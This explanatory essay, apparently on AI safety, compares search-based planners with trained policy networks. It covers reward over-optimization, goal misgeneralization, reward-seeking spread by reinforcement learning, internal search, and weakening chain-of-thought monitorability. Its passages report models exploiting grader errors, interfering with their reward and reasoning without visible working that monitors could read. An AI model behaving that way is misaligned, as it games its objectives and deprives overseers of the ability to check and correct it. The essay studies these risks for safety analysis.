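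Larger reward models and more training data improved the true scores. A penalty on divergence, like the one in the earlier three-action example, did not improve the true score at any given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping it early, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in these methods too, and the formula that describes it in reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

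Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement over the original model is

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a typical question. The value of p reflects how well comparisons from one question carry over to others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better.

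The divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. But collecting more comparisons raises the limit on improvement only modestly. With p = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 20 per cent.

The limit applies to any policy based on the comparisons, whether a program selects answers at run time or the developer has trained the preference into the model. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form fitted the results closely, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the model's probabilities. The comparisons came from a large reward model instead of people, as in Gao and colleagues' study, so neither study shows what would happen with real human judgements.

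Without run-time search, no program ranks the model's answers during use, so an unusual question can't lead a search to new errors in the score. The network can only repeat exploits it learned in training, though it may repeat them where they don't apply. However, these exploits are harder to correct. Fixing a fault in a reward model used for best-of-n takes effect from the next answer, while a network that has learned to exploit the fault needs further training.

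### A wrong learned goal

*Goal misgeneralization* happens when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. For example, the cart learned to drive to the lamp instead of the marker.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. The agent was a policy network trained by reinforcement learning, with no search program around it.

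"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so a million more levels of the same kind would not have separated them. Varying the coin's position would have separated them, but someone would have had to realize beforehand that the position mattered. A system with a broader task may face a great many such coincidences.

Millidge recognized misgeneralization as the main remaining risk, but expected an amortized system to behave much as it had in the past. The CoinRun agent did behave as it had before, and it missed the coin because it kept running to the right. The same action can have different results when the situation changes, so consistent behaviour does little to guarantee safety.

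Here, removing search can introduce a risk. A planner with the written objective "reach the coin" and an accurate forward model would go to the coin wherever it was. A trained network that replaces the planner has to learn that goal from examples. The planner's designer may also write down the wrong objective, but an engineer can at least read that objective and change it.

On the other hand, a policy network is probably worse at pursuing a wrong goal once its usual methods stop working. If someone builds a wall across the level, a planner can find a way round it, while the network may run into it. This was Demski's reason for thinking that controllers without search might be less worrying. Removing search can limit how resourcefully a system pursues a wrong goal, though it does little to prevent the system from having one.

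### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

More varied training is the obvious remedy for coincidences like the coin's position, but recent work suggests it may also encourage a more general kind of wrong goal.

Reinforcement learning can spread traits that nobody rewards. Suppose a model is rewarded only for right answers, and half of its answers begin with a list of steps. Those answers are right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the rest. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its success rate, the share with a list rises from 50 to 60 per cent after one round, then to 69 and 77, and passes 98 per cent after ten.

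*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with success. In a small artificial problem, the researchers left a trait out of the reward but made it correlate with good actions. The trait became more common during training, and it became rarer when they reversed the correlation. If no action showed the trait at the start, it could not spread.

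*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A model that works out what the grader will reward and then does it can use the same approach in programming, mathematics and customer service.

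Variety in the training environments could favor a general strategy over habits that each suit one environment. If 1,000 training updates all come from one environment, all of them can reinforce a habit that suits it. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only ten can reinforce each environment's own habit, while all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model had the same structure, with run-time optimization as the general strategy.

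*Physics of RL* develops the idea in a mathematical toy model. In each environment, the AI being trained either reasons about the reward (reward-seeking) or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Whichever approach succeeds more often becomes more common, improves with practice, and partly carries over to similar environments. Reward-seeking can take over despite being very rare at first if training includes enough different environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments are needed.

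The result depends on favourable assumptions. Reasoning about the reward must give better results on average and transfer between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The post also assumes that improving at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about the reward, which its author considers probably unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training in varied environments may therefore favour harmless general skills as much as it favours reasoning about the reward.

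There is little direct evidence yet. In the experiment that changed models' beliefs about their graders, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, but vigji (2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

Reward-seeking doesn't require search either. Another reader of *Physics of RL* distinguished whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats its own reward process as something it can influence, two questions that discussions of the topic tend to merge. A policy network might interfere with its reward by accident and score well. Each update would then make the interference more frequent until it was reliable, without the network ever having to foresee the result.

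### Search that comes back

A model can still search internally after a developer removes its external planner. Millidge thought in 2022 that powerful search inside a network would be difficult, because the networks of the time had a fixed number of layers and couldn't loop or branch. Some of his readers found this overconfident. Researchers have since found at least a local form of search in a Sokoban network that loops, and look-ahead in a chess network that doesn't.

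Millidge also allowed for search spread over several passes, if each pass could leave information for the next. Reasoning models now do this routinely by writing out their reasoning, so a model's plans may still improve with more run-time compute after its developers have removed every search program. In that case, the first step of Millidge's argument applies to the model, at least in part.

Other people can also add search back. Suppose a customer writes a program that asks a model for four possible next steps towards a goal, asks it to predict the result of each, and repeats this from every predicted result. After eight rounds the program has 65,536 plans. It asks the model to score them and carries out the one with the highest score. Each reply from the model is an amortized prediction, but the program is a planner by the definition used here.

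A good network makes such programs practical. If each of the eight steps could be any of 1,000 raw actions, the program would have 10²⁴ plans to score. The network reduces this number by generating only sensible steps, which can be high-level, such as "book a venue" instead of a series of mouse clicks. One of Millidge's readers was more worried about this kind of hybrid than about either method alone. A developer who improves the network but avoids search still makes it easier for someone else to add search later.

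A company that runs the model on its own computers can limit how long the model reasons and how many requests each customer makes. It loses that control if it publishes the weights. An assessment of the model without search therefore applies only to the setup in which the model was assessed.

### What an inspector can read

Planners have one safety advantage, which is that their objective is written down and they can record every option they evaluate. For example, when the cart is at 10 and the marker is at 4, the record of a planner that scores moves in steps of 0.1 can show that it chose −3.7, with a predicted total cost of 58.25, over −3.8, with 58.27. An inspector can check the prediction against what the cart does next, correct the objective, or add a rule that rejects any plan that crosses a set limit.

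A policy network trained for the same task produces only the move. An inspector can read all its weights, but they aren't labeled to show which ones encode the goal. Probes can sometimes recover a plan from a network's activations, but doing so for a small Sokoban network took years of research.

The difference is smaller for planners used on difficult tasks. People can inspect AlphaZero's search tree, but the values in it come from a neural network and are no easier to explain than a policy's choices. AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second, so the tree is also far too large for anyone to read in full. A program can still scan the tree for particular moves, which it can't do with a policy network's alternatives because they are never written out.

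For language models, written reasoning partly makes up for the missing record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning do far better than monitors that see only its actions and final answers, and that monitoring works better when models reason for longer. Removing run-time search could therefore make a language model harder to monitor, because written reasoning is both the main place where the model can carry out a long search and the best source of information about what it is doing.

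That source is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to the technical paper behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One change is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), reports that, with no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems in the institute's mathematics tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

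As with earlier models, this doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra searches internally, but assuming that a model without written reasoning only reacts by habit could be a serious mistake.

The ability to reason without writing seems to come from ordinary improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress in this stage by *perplexity*. A perplexity of five means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect.

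draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity, and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. The theoretical results on repeated layers explain why this could help.

Developers lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything, so this loss of visibility would continue even if no company tried to make its models harder to inspect. A rule against written reasoning, meant to prevent search, would give developers another reason to build models that do the same work without writing it out.

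### The risks compared

The table assumes that a developer replaces a planner with a trained network.

| Risk | Effect of removing run-time search | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extra run-time compute leads to plans unlike any before | Removed | The network answers in one fixed calculation, and nobody builds a search around it |
| The system carries out a plan that nobody foresaw | Reduced if the network copies people; otherwise largely moved to training | Whether reinforcement learning or a search produced the training data |
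| Optimization during use finds new errors in the score | Removed | No program ranks the network's outputs |
| The system exploits errors in the score that it met in training | Moved to training | How accurate the score is, and how strongly training optimizes it |
| The system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend | Moved to training | Whether the training data separate the intended goal from others that fit |
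| The system finds new ways to pursue a wrong goal | Reduced | How well the network copes with unfamiliar situations |
| Search continues inside the network | Made harder to see | The network's design and training |
| Search returns through written reasoning or an agent program | Made harder to see, at least for the developer | Who can read the reasoning, and who controls how the model runs |
| Inspectors can't tell why the system chose an action | Made harder to see | How much of the original planner was readable, and whether the new system writes out its reasoning |
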